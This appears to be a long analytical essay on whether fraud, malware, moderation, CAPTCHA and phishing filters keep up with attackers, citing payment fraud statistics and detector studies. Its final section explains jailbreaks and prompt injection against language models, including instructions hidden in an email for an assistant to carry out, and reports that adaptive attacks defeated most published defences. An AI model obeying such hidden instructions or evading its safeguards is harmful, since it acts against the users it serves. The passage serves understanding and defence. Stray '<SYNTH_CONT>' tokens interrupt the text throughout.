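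One exemption lets a payment firm skip the check when a risk model rates a remote payment as safe, but the firm must then bear the loss if the payment was unauthorised. In 2024, fraud on card payments exempted this way ran at 8 to 9 basis points, barely below the 9.1 for all remote card payments. By selecting safer payments, the models probably just about made up for the missing check.

Criminals have also learned to pass the check by persuading a cardholder to read out the one-time code. They then use it to make a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. British losses from remote purchases fell from £453 million in 2020 to £361 million in 2023, then rose to £424 million in 2025. The number of cases grew by half between 2023 and 2025. UK Finance says codes have at least reduced the average loss per case. If so, criminals have to deceive many more people to steal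 the same amount.

### Payments that the victims make themselves

In an authorised-payment scam, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The account holder logs in from their usual phone, enters the right code and confirms the payment. A filter that looks for intruders therefore has little to detect, and strong authentication only confirms the account holder's identity.

UK Finance has comparable figures for these scams from 2020:

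| Year | Card fraud (basis points) | Card fraud | Break-ins to online, phone and mobile banking | Authorised-payment scams | Total, including cheques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.6 | £574m | £197m | £421m | £1,205m |
| 2021 | 6.3 | £525m | £200m | £583m | £1,314m |
| 2022 | 6.0 | £556m | £163m | £485m | £1,212m |
| 2023 | 5.8 | £551m | £152m | £460m | £1,168m |
| 2024 | 6.0 | £593m | £144m | £484m | £1,228m |
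| 2025 | 5.7 | £595m | £104m | £576m | £1,280m |

Over these five years, the card fraud rate fell by a quarter and losses from banking break-ins almost halved, but scams grew by 37%. Total losses rose by 6% before adjusting for inflation, even though anyone who judged the banks only by their card filters would have seen steady progress.

The mix of scams also changed. In some, the victim means to pay a real solicitor, supplier or bank, and the criminal substitutes another account. Banks can catch many of these by checking whether the name matches the account number. They accounted for more than half of scam losses in 2020 but about a quarter, or £139 million, in 2025. In the others, the victim pays the intended person but has been deceived about an investment, a romance or goods. These cost £437 million in 2025, up 35% in a year. Name checks don't catch them because the name matches, and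 people who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings. Romance scams also start with small payments and average about ten per case, so the early ones look ordinary.

Labels for such scams can be years late, because UK Finance counts a loss when someone confirms the fraud and people may take years to realise that an investment was fake. Part of the rise in 2025 therefore belongs to earlier years. Corrections can also be large. According to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, UK Finance first reported that scam cases had fallen by 20% in 2024, and credited better detection technology and greater public awareness. A year later, it revised the fall to 0.4%.

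Continental Europe shows the same shift. Fraud by bank transfer in the EEA rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4%, to €1.3 billion. Criminals who manipulated the payer took 65% of the transfer losses in 2023 and 74% in 2024, which accounts for the entire increase. Total fraud was 0.002% of all payments in each year from 2022 to 2024. That figure isn't reassuring, because losses could grow by two thirds and still round to 0.002%, and because the denominator is mostly large bank transfers, many of them between companies.

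The most recent figures continue the trend. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025, transfer fraud in the euro area rose by about 15% on a year earlier, while card fraud fell slightly. The value of card payments grew by 6.9% over the same period and that of transfers by 0.6%, according to the ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026). Fraud per euro paid therefore fell by at least 6% for cards and rose by about 14% for transfers. In Belgium, transfers made up over 83% of the money stolen in 2025, although three quarters of the cases involved cards, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026).

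### Did the fraud move?

The case for displacement rests on the order of events. After banks made cards hard to copy, fraud concentrated online. When banks then asked for codes, criminals began tricking people into revealing them or sending the money themselves. After banks started checking that names matched accounts, scams in which the name is correct grew. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud that were dominant when it became mandatory, but that manipulation of payers is rising. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* also describes single attacks that combine cards, digital wallets, instant transfers and other people's bank accounts.

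However, the British figures don't fit a simple transfer of losses. If blocked card thieves and hackers had turned to scams, scam losses should rise when other losses fall. That happened in two of the five year-on-year changes, 2021 and 2025. Both kinds of loss fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024. In 2021 and 2025, scam losses rose by two to three times as much as other losses fell, so displacement could explain only part of the growth. Late reporting of scams makes this comparison less exact, but it would have to be very uneven to produce the pattern by itself.

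Comparing the two kinds of scam leads to a similar conclusion. Losses from diverted payments fell by at least £70 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses to fake sellers, romance scams and fake investments rose by at least £225 million. Most of that rise must have come from somewhere other than diverted payments. Two thirds of scam cases now begin online, and more people shop, invest and meet partners there, so these scams might have grown even if banks had not improved anything.

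Fraud also follows customers from one service to another. Between 2020 and 2025, web banking losses fell from £160 million to £53 million, while banking app losses doubled from £22 million to £44 million. UK Finance attributes this largely to customers switching from websites to apps, although it looks like displacement. None of these series tracks individual criminals, so they can't show whether the people who once copied cards now run investment scams.

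I would expect a filter that merely diverted its attackers to leave the total growing about as fast as payments do.

 

British card spending rose by about 38% between 2020 and 2025, judging by the losses and rates in the table, while total fraud losses rose by 6%. Some fraud probably moved, but the defences also seem to have prevented a good deal.

### What deserves the credit

For counterfeit cards, nearly all the credit belongs to the chip. It removed the weakness that criminals exploited, and no classifier had to recognise anything. For the wider fall in British card fraud since 2020, the banks' own figures allow a rough division. They count the fraud they prevented as well as the fraud that succeeded:

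| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted card fraud, in basis points of spending | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| Share stopped | 63% | 69% |
| Successful card fraud, in basis points | 7.6 | 5.7 |

Fraud attempts fell by a tenth relative to spending, and the share that succeeded fell by a sixth. Better prevention therefore explains somewhat more than half of the improvement. If the banks had still stopped only 63% of attempted fraud in 2025, they would have lost about £115 million more.

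Classifiers account for only part of that sum, which covers all the banks' prevention work, including one-time codes. The estimate is also uncertain, because a blocked payment has no victim to confirm that it was fraud, and banks have an interest in a large figure. The share stopped also doesn't account for genuine payments that banks wrongly blocked, so part of the gain could come from stricter thresholds.

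Refunds mainly change who pays. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of scams in which the victim authorises the payment, within limits on the amount and the type of payment. Across all such scams, victims got back 42% of their money in 2020 and 61% in 2025. Their remaining loss fell from £246 million to £222 million, even though criminals took £156 million more in 2025 than in 2020.

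Making banks refund scam victims should give them a reason to build better filters. In the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards, so banks there have had less to gain from stopping a fraudulent transfer than a fraudulent card payment. But British scam losses rose by 19% in the first full year of compulsory refunds. Many of those scams may have started before the rule took effect, so it is too early to tell whether the incentive works.

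## Malware, harmful content and CAPTCHAs: does the email pattern repeat?

Mail providers can check where a message came from as well as what it contains, and banks can put a chip in every card. Other defenders have less evidence to work with. Antivirus programs must judge files that nobody has seen before, social platforms must work out what a post means, and websites must tell people from programs using only what arrives through a browser. If maintenance keeps a filter working, then in all three areas old filters should fail and maintained ones should keep up, as in email.

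### Why mixed dates flatter a malware detector

Researchers have reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detectors of Android malware. F1 combines precision (P) and the catch rate (R) into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that unrealistic tests had inflated many of these scores. Researchers commonly shuffle all their apps, divide them into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested it on every part. But malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family of 100 variants first appeared in June 2016. After shuffling, about 90 of them are in the training data, so the detector easily recognises the rest. In real use, a detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had none of them in its training data.

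To measure the difference, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malware, close to estimates of the real share. They tested two well-known detectors. Drebin looks for features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions in the app's code call which others.

| Dates of the apps | Drebin's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
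| All three years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When the malware and the legitimate apps come from different periods, a detector can score well just by recognising an app's age, for example from functions found only in newer versions of Android. Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam filter made the same mistake with message headers.

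In the realistic test, Drebin caught 48% of the malware in an average month and MaMaDroid only 20%, although about three quarters of the apps they flagged were malware. The performance of a third detector, which applied deep learning to Drebin's features, declined more slowly, but it caught only 53%. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 also came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware, and such a high share inflates precision.

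Malware writers had little reason to evade these research detectors in particular, so the results show how quickly a detector loses accuracy when it isn't updated, not how well it would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Twelve years without an update

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, followed frozen detectors for much longer. They gathered just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and trained four kinds of detector on the first two years. The most accurate of the four on fresh apps had these average error rates:

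| Test apps | Malware missed | Legitimate apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of 2013 and of 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As in the email example, precision would show little of this decline. If malware made up 10% of apps, precision would fall only from 80% to 75% while the catch rate fell from 98% to 36%.

Detection declined unevenly. It got much worse between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and dropped again in 2024. On an older set of apps from 2012 to 2018, the same kind of detector missed 22% of malware in the first test year, 48% in the second and an average of 45% over the next four. So a frozen detector may get much worse early on, then improve or decline depending on which malware is circulating. Of the 1,380 malware families that Haque and colleagues identified, only ten appeared in every year through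 2024.

Both studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it, and as legitimate if none does. Malware that every engine missed would therefore count as legitimate. The studies can show how far a frozen detector falls behind the antivirus engines, but not how much malware those engines also miss.

### How much relabelling brings back

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested how much a detector's performance recovers when analysts label only a few new apps. Every month, they picked the apps each detector classified with the least confidence and retrained it with the correct labels for those apps. The table shows the average monthly F1 over the two test years.

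| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 5% of the apps brought more than four fifths of the improvement from labelling all of them. That is about 150 apps a month, or two days' work for an average company, based on an estimate of 80 a day cited by Pendlebury and colleagues. Even with every app labelled, neither detector regained its score on mixed dates, probably because new malware arrives before anyone has labelled it. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

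The real flow of malware is far larger than this sample. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, put it at nearly 300,000 new Android samples a month. Labelling 5% of one month's samples would take 188 days at 80 a day. A defender may need far fewer labels, though, if most new samples are slight variations on old ones.

Defenders can also improve a detector's score without new labels, but doing so makes things worse for legitimate users. When Pendlebury and colleagues quarantined the apps that Drebin was unsure about, about one in seven of all apps, Drebin's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.72. Training MaMaDroid on equal amounts of malware and legitimate software raised its F1 from 0.32 to 0.53, but also raised the number of legitimate apps it wrongly flagged from 274 to 4,160.

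CITADEL gets more out of each label by also learning from unlabelled apps. It makes two altered copies of an app's feature list, one with about 1% of the features flipped and one with about 5%. If the detector classifies the lightly altered copy with at least 95% confidence, it learns to classify the other copy the same way. Suppose an app contains a familiar sign of malware and a new one. When the heavier alteration hides the familiar sign, the detector has to rely on the new one, and so learns it without an analyst's label. Analysts label only the apps that are hardest to classify or most unlike earlier ones.

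With labels for 40% of the samples, CITADEL reached an F1 of 0.94 on seven years of apps, slightly above the 0.92 of an earlier relabelling method. On LAMDA, which covers twelve years, CITADEL reached 0.78 and the earlier method 0.43. On another twelve-year dataset, built from MaMaDroid-style features, CITADEL reached 0.45. The choice of features therefore seems to matter at least as much as the retraining method.

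A detector that learns from its own verdicts can also reinforce its own mistakes, a risk that Haque and colleagues call self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) concludes that such self-labelling can delay a detector's ageing but that real labels may become necessary at some point. *SEED* (2026) adds the assumption that the defender can no longer use all of the old training data when updating the detector.

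### Antivirus products that somebody maintains

Commercial products score far higher than any of these research detectors. The test lab AV-Comparatives opens malicious web links on an up-to-date Windows 11 computer and checks whether each product prevents the infection. Its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) gave seven of 20 products the top award. A discussion on the MalwareTips forum, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, quotes two of the scores. Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of 400 threats and no legitimate files, while an ESET product blocked 98.5% of the threats and two legitimate files.

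Other tests give similar results. The three best business products scored 99.8% in AV-Comparatives' test of 400 cases, according to a press release that J-Stories published as *independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*. In AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026), Elastic Defend blocked all 395 samples. AVLab gives its top certificate only to products that block at least 99.6%.

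The tests are too small to tell the best products apart. A product that misses one of 400 threats could have a true miss rate from almost zero to about 1.4%. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026) also warns that a perfect score applies only to the widespread malware in the test. Since the start of 2026, the lab has collected slightly more cases than it needs and dropped some of those that every product caught. If it starts with 120 cases and drops 20, a product with two misses scores 98.0% instead of 98.3%. This makes the test a little harder, so scores from 2026 aren't exactly comparable with earlier ones.

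The gap between 99% and LAMDA's 36% doesn't measure the value of maintenance, because the first figure comes from Windows products and the second from Android research programs. Commercial products also monitor programs as they run, while the detectors in TESSERACT and LAMDA examine an app without running it. In AVLab's test, Elastic Defend stopped 366 samples before they started and 29 only once they were running.

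That probably explains part of the gap. A malware writer can easily rearrange code or request different permissions, but ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, and a program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere. Encryption alone isn't proof of malware, because some legitimate programs also encrypt files, for example to make backups.

### What platforms count as harmful content

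YouTube and Meta instead publish estimates of how many views go to content that breaks their rules. YouTube's figure, the violative view rate, is a share of all views and excludes spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers check the videos in a sample of views, and the company estimates the rate from their decisions. Meta's figure, called prevalence, covers Facebook and Instagram. Both companies write the rules and run the measurement.

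Neither figure measures the share of banned videos that the filter catches. If people upload twice as many banned videos and the filter catches the same share, the violative view rate roughly doubles. The rate falls, even if the filter catches no more banned videos, when YouTube recommends fewer doubtful videos or removes bad ones after 10 views instead of 1,000.

| Last quarter of | Share of YouTube views that broke the rules |
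|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| 2022 | 0.09–0.11% |
| 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

Most of the fall in YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to banned videos, came in the first year. By YouTube's own figures, the rate then levelled off, staying between 0.08% and 0.14% from the middle of 2021 to the end of 2024. YouTube already had several years of results when it announced the measure in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. The NZ Herald reported that the company wouldn't give the total number of views. At 0.09%, every billion views would include about 900,000 views of banned videos.

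Rule changes can move the rate even if the filter and the videos stay the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 raised the rate slightly. Some videos that had been allowed now counted as violations.

In January 2025, by contrast, Meta relaxed its rules. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the company rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Newly allowed posts no longer count towards prevalence, so the figure for hateful content could fall while users see more of what the old rules banned.

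Meta also set out to remove fewer posts by mistake. It said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut such mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision in autumn 2025 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was still wrong.

Violent and graphic content has its own category, separate from hate speech. Its share of Facebook views roughly tripled in a year and a half:

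| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | What Meta said about the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers, introduced in Q3 |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By Meta's account, the increase has at least four causes, so the first and last figures alone don't show that attackers wore the filter down. One cause is Meta's decision to remove less. Another, described in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), is that reviewers began labelling the samples differently. Nobody outside the company can work out how much each cause contributed. Over the first half of 2026, the share of views that went to nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models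 that closed gaps in enforcement.

The next reports will be even harder to compare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI tools will help measure prevalence from then on. If these tools resemble the ones that remove posts, both may miss the same posts, and a weakness in the filter would then lower the published prevalence figure.

Outside counts avoid some of these problems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and the six months after Meta's change. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), the group found a sharp rise in violent threats. Unlike Meta's figures, the group's counts use the same standard for both periods. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the new policy from that of a change in the political mood, and comments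 to politicians aren't typical of Facebook.

### When users reword banned terms

Users replace words they expect a platform to remove or hide, for example writing "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex". Graham expected such misspellings to give spam away.

His argument works less well on social media, because filters' false positives have driven legitimate users to adopt the same disguises. Someone grieving for a friend or a suicide prevention group may write "unalive" for fear of losing the post. If the platform blocks that word, it silences them too, but if it allows the word, people who encourage suicide can also use it.

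Rewording has a drawback, though, because readers have to understand the new term. Once strangers can understand it, the platform's reviewers can too. A small group can change its private code whenever it likes, but it can't use that code to reach a large audience.

### CAPTCHAs and the machines that solve them

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to let people into a website and keep programs out. In the earliest ones, visitors had to type distorted letters. Computer vision improved, and by 2014 automated tools could read such text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Websites moved on to having visitors pick out objects in photographs, slide puzzle pieces into place and rotate images.

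Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each, and compared their results with those of the best programs in earlier research. A CAPTCHA is a filter, so a program that fails is correctly caught, and a person who fails is a false positive.

| Test | Time for people | People who fail | Time for programs | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 16–50% | under 1 s | 0.2% |
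| Google's reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 s | 19% | 17.5 s | 15% |
| hCAPTCHA, images | 18–32 s | 19–29% | 14.9 s | 2% |
| Geetest, puzzle piece | 28–30 s | not known | 5.3 s | 4% |

On these figures, all three CAPTCHAs with results for both people and programs stopped people more often than programs. Programs passed hCAPTCHA more often than they failed it.

The comparison is inexact because the people and the programs faced different puzzles at different times. The failure rates for distorted text are also too high. Searles and colleagues had no answer key, so they counted how often at least two of three people gave the same answer. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement from 65% to 85% of the puzzles. The programs also weren't clearly faster on Google's images, since they took 17.5 seconds, which is within the range for people. But image recognition has improved since 2023, so programs probably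 compare better with people now.

Making the puzzles harder didn't restore the difference. On hCAPTCHA's difficult setting, people's failure rate rose from 19% to 29%. People took an average of 0.09 seconds longer for each year of age. In a separate experiment, 30% of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. Participants were more than twice as likely to give up when the CAPTCHAs were part of creating an account, which is closer to how people normally meet them. Some may have quit for other reasons, such as boredom.

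*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA on a real website, concludes that website owners should stop using this kind of test.

Even a puzzle that no program could solve wouldn't keep attackers out, because they can pay people to solve it. Searles and colleagues describe CAPTCHA farms, where low-paid workers solve the puzzles all day. The website lets the attacker in because a real person passed the test. A CAPTCHA can at best make each attempt cost money, which may deter someone who wants a million accounts but not someone who wants ten.

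### From puzzles to behaviour

Websites have responded by watching how visitors behave. Google's checkbox service also analyses the visitor's behaviour and shows image puzzles only to some people. Slider tests check the timing of the movement for signs that a program is moving the slider. Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites and found 12 that had CAPTCHA code but never showed them a puzzle.

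Checking users' behaviour without a visible puzzle suits most legitimate users, who do nothing extra. Google's checkbox took a median of 3.7 seconds, the shortest of any test in the study. Attackers also find it harder to learn what the website measures when there is no visible puzzle. But programs can imitate behaviour, and in earlier research one program passed the checkbox test every time, in 1.4 seconds.

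Signals from the visitor's device or network may be harder to fake, because an attacker posing as a thousand customers needs a thousand plausible devices or addresses, though hijacked computers can supply those easily. Such signals also disadvantage people who protect their privacy. Searles and colleagues visited every site a second time through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, because Tor users reportedly get more CAPTCHAs and harder ones.

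### Cheap to give and costly to copy

Whether a filter's owner can keep up with attackers seems to depend on finding a signal that is easy for legitimate users to give but hard for attackers to copy. Distorted text was such a signal when people could read it in a few seconds and programs couldn't. Now a puzzle that takes 25 seconds uses up about 6,900 hours of people's time for every million sign-ups, while an attacker can run many copies of a program at once. A harder puzzle takes people even longer but doesn't necessarily slow the program.

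Maintaining a filter works against spam, and to some extent against malware, because the defender can keep relying on signals that the attacker can't easily avoid or fake. A spammer can't easily fake a history of legitimate mail. Ransomware can't make money without interfering with its victim's files, which an honest app has no need to do.

Harmful content is harder to filter. A post that sells fake medicine must include a link or a way to pay, just as spam does. But a threat can work without either, as long as its target understands it, and journalists, victims and people making jokes use the same words. Sometimes only the context distinguishes a threat from these other uses, and judging that takes a person or a model that understands the exchange. Platforms can still keep exposure low, as YouTube's figures suggest, but they depend more on judgement and on how they define harmful content.

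The condition has two weaknesses as a guide for defenders. Attackers can steal a signal that they can't copy, for example by sending phishing from a hijacked business account. A signal can also become much easier to copy for reasons unrelated to the filter. Distorted-text CAPTCHAs stopped working largely because computer vision improved, and most of the researchers behind that progress weren't trying to break into websites.

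## Has generative AI changed the balance?

Language models write fluent text at almost no cost. They may make wording an unreliable sign of spam, just as computer vision made distorted letters an unreliable test for bots. Filters and readers have long treated clumsy English and identical sentences as signs of spam, and a spammer who can generate a thousand well-written versions of one sales pitch avoids both. But mail providers can use the same models to read incoming messages, and the spammer still needs a trusted sending address and a way to collect money.

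*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) concludes that large language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they benefit defenders. If so, the effect should be visible in the mail people receive.

### How much spam comes from a machine

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company to estimate how much malicious email language models had written. The researchers ran detectors of machine-written text on emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the researchers could use those emails to estimate how often the detectors mistook human writing for a machine's. By April 2025, they attributed 51% of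 spam to a language model, but only 14% of the emails in which a criminal asks someone at a company to send money.

Barracuda had already caught these emails, so the figures can't show whether machine-written spam gets past filters more easily. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* covers phishing that got past filters, because it counts what users found in their inboxes and reported. Hoxhunt, which has 4 million users, put the machine-made share at under 5% in each of the first 11 months of 2025. The share jumped to 56% in December and was still 40% in January 2026.

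The two estimates measure different things. Barracuda's partners judged the writing, while Hoxhunt's signs of AI included explanatory comments in an email's HTML code, according to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026). An attacker can delete such comments, and a well-written email may never have had any. A jump from 4% to 56% in one month also looks more like a few large campaigns, or a new tool that many criminals bought, than a change in how attackers in general work. Both companies sell protection against phishing, so neither is a neutral source.

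Machine writing had become common in spam by early 2025, but the leading products in Virus Bulletin's 2026 tests missed far less spam than in 2010. This suggests that machine writing has not defeated filters that are maintained.

The number of attacks hasn't risen sharply either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, counts phishing websites. Its *Trends Report Q4 2025* describes the pace in 2025 as high but steady, with 3.8 million sites over the year. Its *Trends Report Q2 2026* lists 425,808 sites for June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, when there were 597,789. These counts include only reported sites, and one site can serve any number of emails.

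### What attackers use the models for

Attackers seem to use language models mostly to edit their writing. Barracuda found that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one another. Spammers already had to vary every copy, and a model makes that easier. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, one of the Columbia researchers said nobody should worry about machine-generated spam for now, as long as it remains text.

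Few attackers appear to use personal details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that models wrote from people's social media posts with real phishing emails reported to APWG. Between 75% and 92% of the models' emails counted as personalised, but only 8.6% of the real ones did. The real emails were the 3,937 in a sample of 6,000 that had been classed as targeted, though some of them may not have been.

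Some of the larger changes in phishing need no AI. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to sort the emails by theme and by the action they requested, and checked its answers against 1,000 emails that two researchers had labelled. 73% of the emails still asked the victim to follow a link. But among fake invoices, the share that asked for a phone call or other contact outside email rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

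A phone number gives a filter no web page to inspect. Many of these invoices also arrive as PDFs in emails with little text, so a filter that reads only the email has almost nothing to judge. Park and colleagues found that 64.6% of all the PDFs combined an invoice, a request for contact and the name of a private company. Attackers had moved the evidence of fraud to where filters were weaker, as they did with picture spam in 2006.

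Attackers also still pad their messages with innocent words. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports Barracuda's claim that hidden harmless text helped more than a million phishing emails get past filters, including AI-based ones. Fawcett described much the same trick in 2003. The claim is weak evidence that filters have become less effective, because the OECD entry is machine-written and doesn't give the number of such emails that filters blocked.

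### Do more people fall for it?

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-written phishing on about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For each person with a public profile, a program searched the web for their email address, had small, freely available models summarise the results, and had a model write a personalised email. A researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand. Other employees received one of two standard messages.

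| Email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Standard, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the third row because they divided by emails sent. They conclude that personalisation by a model almost tripled the click rate, but most recipients of the standard messages had no public profile, and people without one clicked less. Among the roughly 600 people who had a profile and got a standard message, about 7% clicked when a model wrote it and 5% when a person did. Against this fairer baseline, personalisation produced one and a half to two times as many clicks.

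The model's standard message did no better than the ordinary template, so fluent text alone brought no gain. The person writing by hand still did best, although with only 99 emails the true rate could be from 17% to 34%. In the 2024 study of automated phishing, by contrast, models and human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary scams. Better models might explain the different result, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used ones that an attacker could run privately. They also warned staff about the phishing exercise in advance, which probably lowered all their rates.

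The models' biggest effect was on price. The automatic emails cost about 3 cents each, or 29 cents per click. Each email made by hand took seven minutes, or about half an hour of skilled work per click.

The emails did not go through the university's filter during the click test. When the researchers did run them through it, the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949. This result may overstate how well such emails evade filters, because the links led to a harmless training page instead of a malicious site that the filter could have detected. Czybik and colleagues also note that the sender names would have identified the campaign once somebody knew what to look for. That helps against a large campaign, but not against an attacker who emails only five people.

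### Google's figures for its own filters

Google added a language model to Gmail's defences in 2024. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that this model alone blocks 20% more spam than before, and that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Wen manages the product, and nobody outside Google has checked either figure.

Google doesn't define the 20% increase. It must refer to something narrower than all spam, such as the spam that one part of the system catches, because Google says Gmail already blocked more than 99.9% of spam.

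The fall in reported scams is more interesting because it concerns scams that the filters missed, and companies rarely publish data on those. It also came during a surge in email traffic. But users report only the scams they notice, so more convincing scams could also lower the figure. Wen also credits all the security features added in the past year, not just the language model.

Wen also writes that the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. This may matter more than the blocking, because a maintained filter depends on fresh labels. A model that sorts users' reports could let a provider respond to a new trick within hours. It could also pass its mistakes on to the filter, as happens with malware detectors that learn from their own verdicts.

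*Our fight against fraud* (Courington, 2026) still gives Gmail's blocking rate as "more than 99.9%", the same as in 2023, so the figure can't show whether the language model helped. Google now reports blocking nearly 15 billion emails a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through.

Google reports that it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, including 602 million linked to scams, and caught over 99% of offending ads before anyone saw them. That percentage can include only ads that Google eventually recognised as offending. Associated Press (2026) adds that Google cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%. If both figures are right, the filter improved without becoming stricter. Google attributes this to a model that considers not only the ad but also the account's age and behaviour, which are harder to fake than a fluent sales pitch.

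A small test from Teesside University looks much worse for the mail providers. Researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to three services. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also blocked 58% to 66% of legitimate model-written emails, so it was only about one and a half times as likely to block a phishing email as a legitimate one.

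The test suggests that the filters were poor at judging well-written text by itself. It doesn't refute Google's 99.9% figure, because a provider sees thousands of copies of a real campaign, often from senders with a bad history, whereas 63 separate test emails probably gave the filters little information beyond the text.

A language model may be better at that. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what the sender intended. But nobody in that test rewrote emails until they got past the model, as an attacker would once a large provider relied on it.

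### Filters that guard language models

Developers also put filters around language models. An input classifier reads what goes into the model and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. These filters face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model working for an innocent user carries them out.

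Hidden instructions are hard to filter because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and can act on either. Suppose an assistant is handling someone's email and finds the sentence "Please send the signed form to the office by Friday." The user may well want the assistant to do that, but a hostile email can contain the same sentence with a different address. A filter can't tell from the words who had the right to ask, so hostile and legitimate text can be almost identical. A spam filter can look for a sales pitch, but an attacker who hides instructions for an assistant needs only an ordinary request.

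Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests, but those tests used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list but over 95% of the adapted ones.

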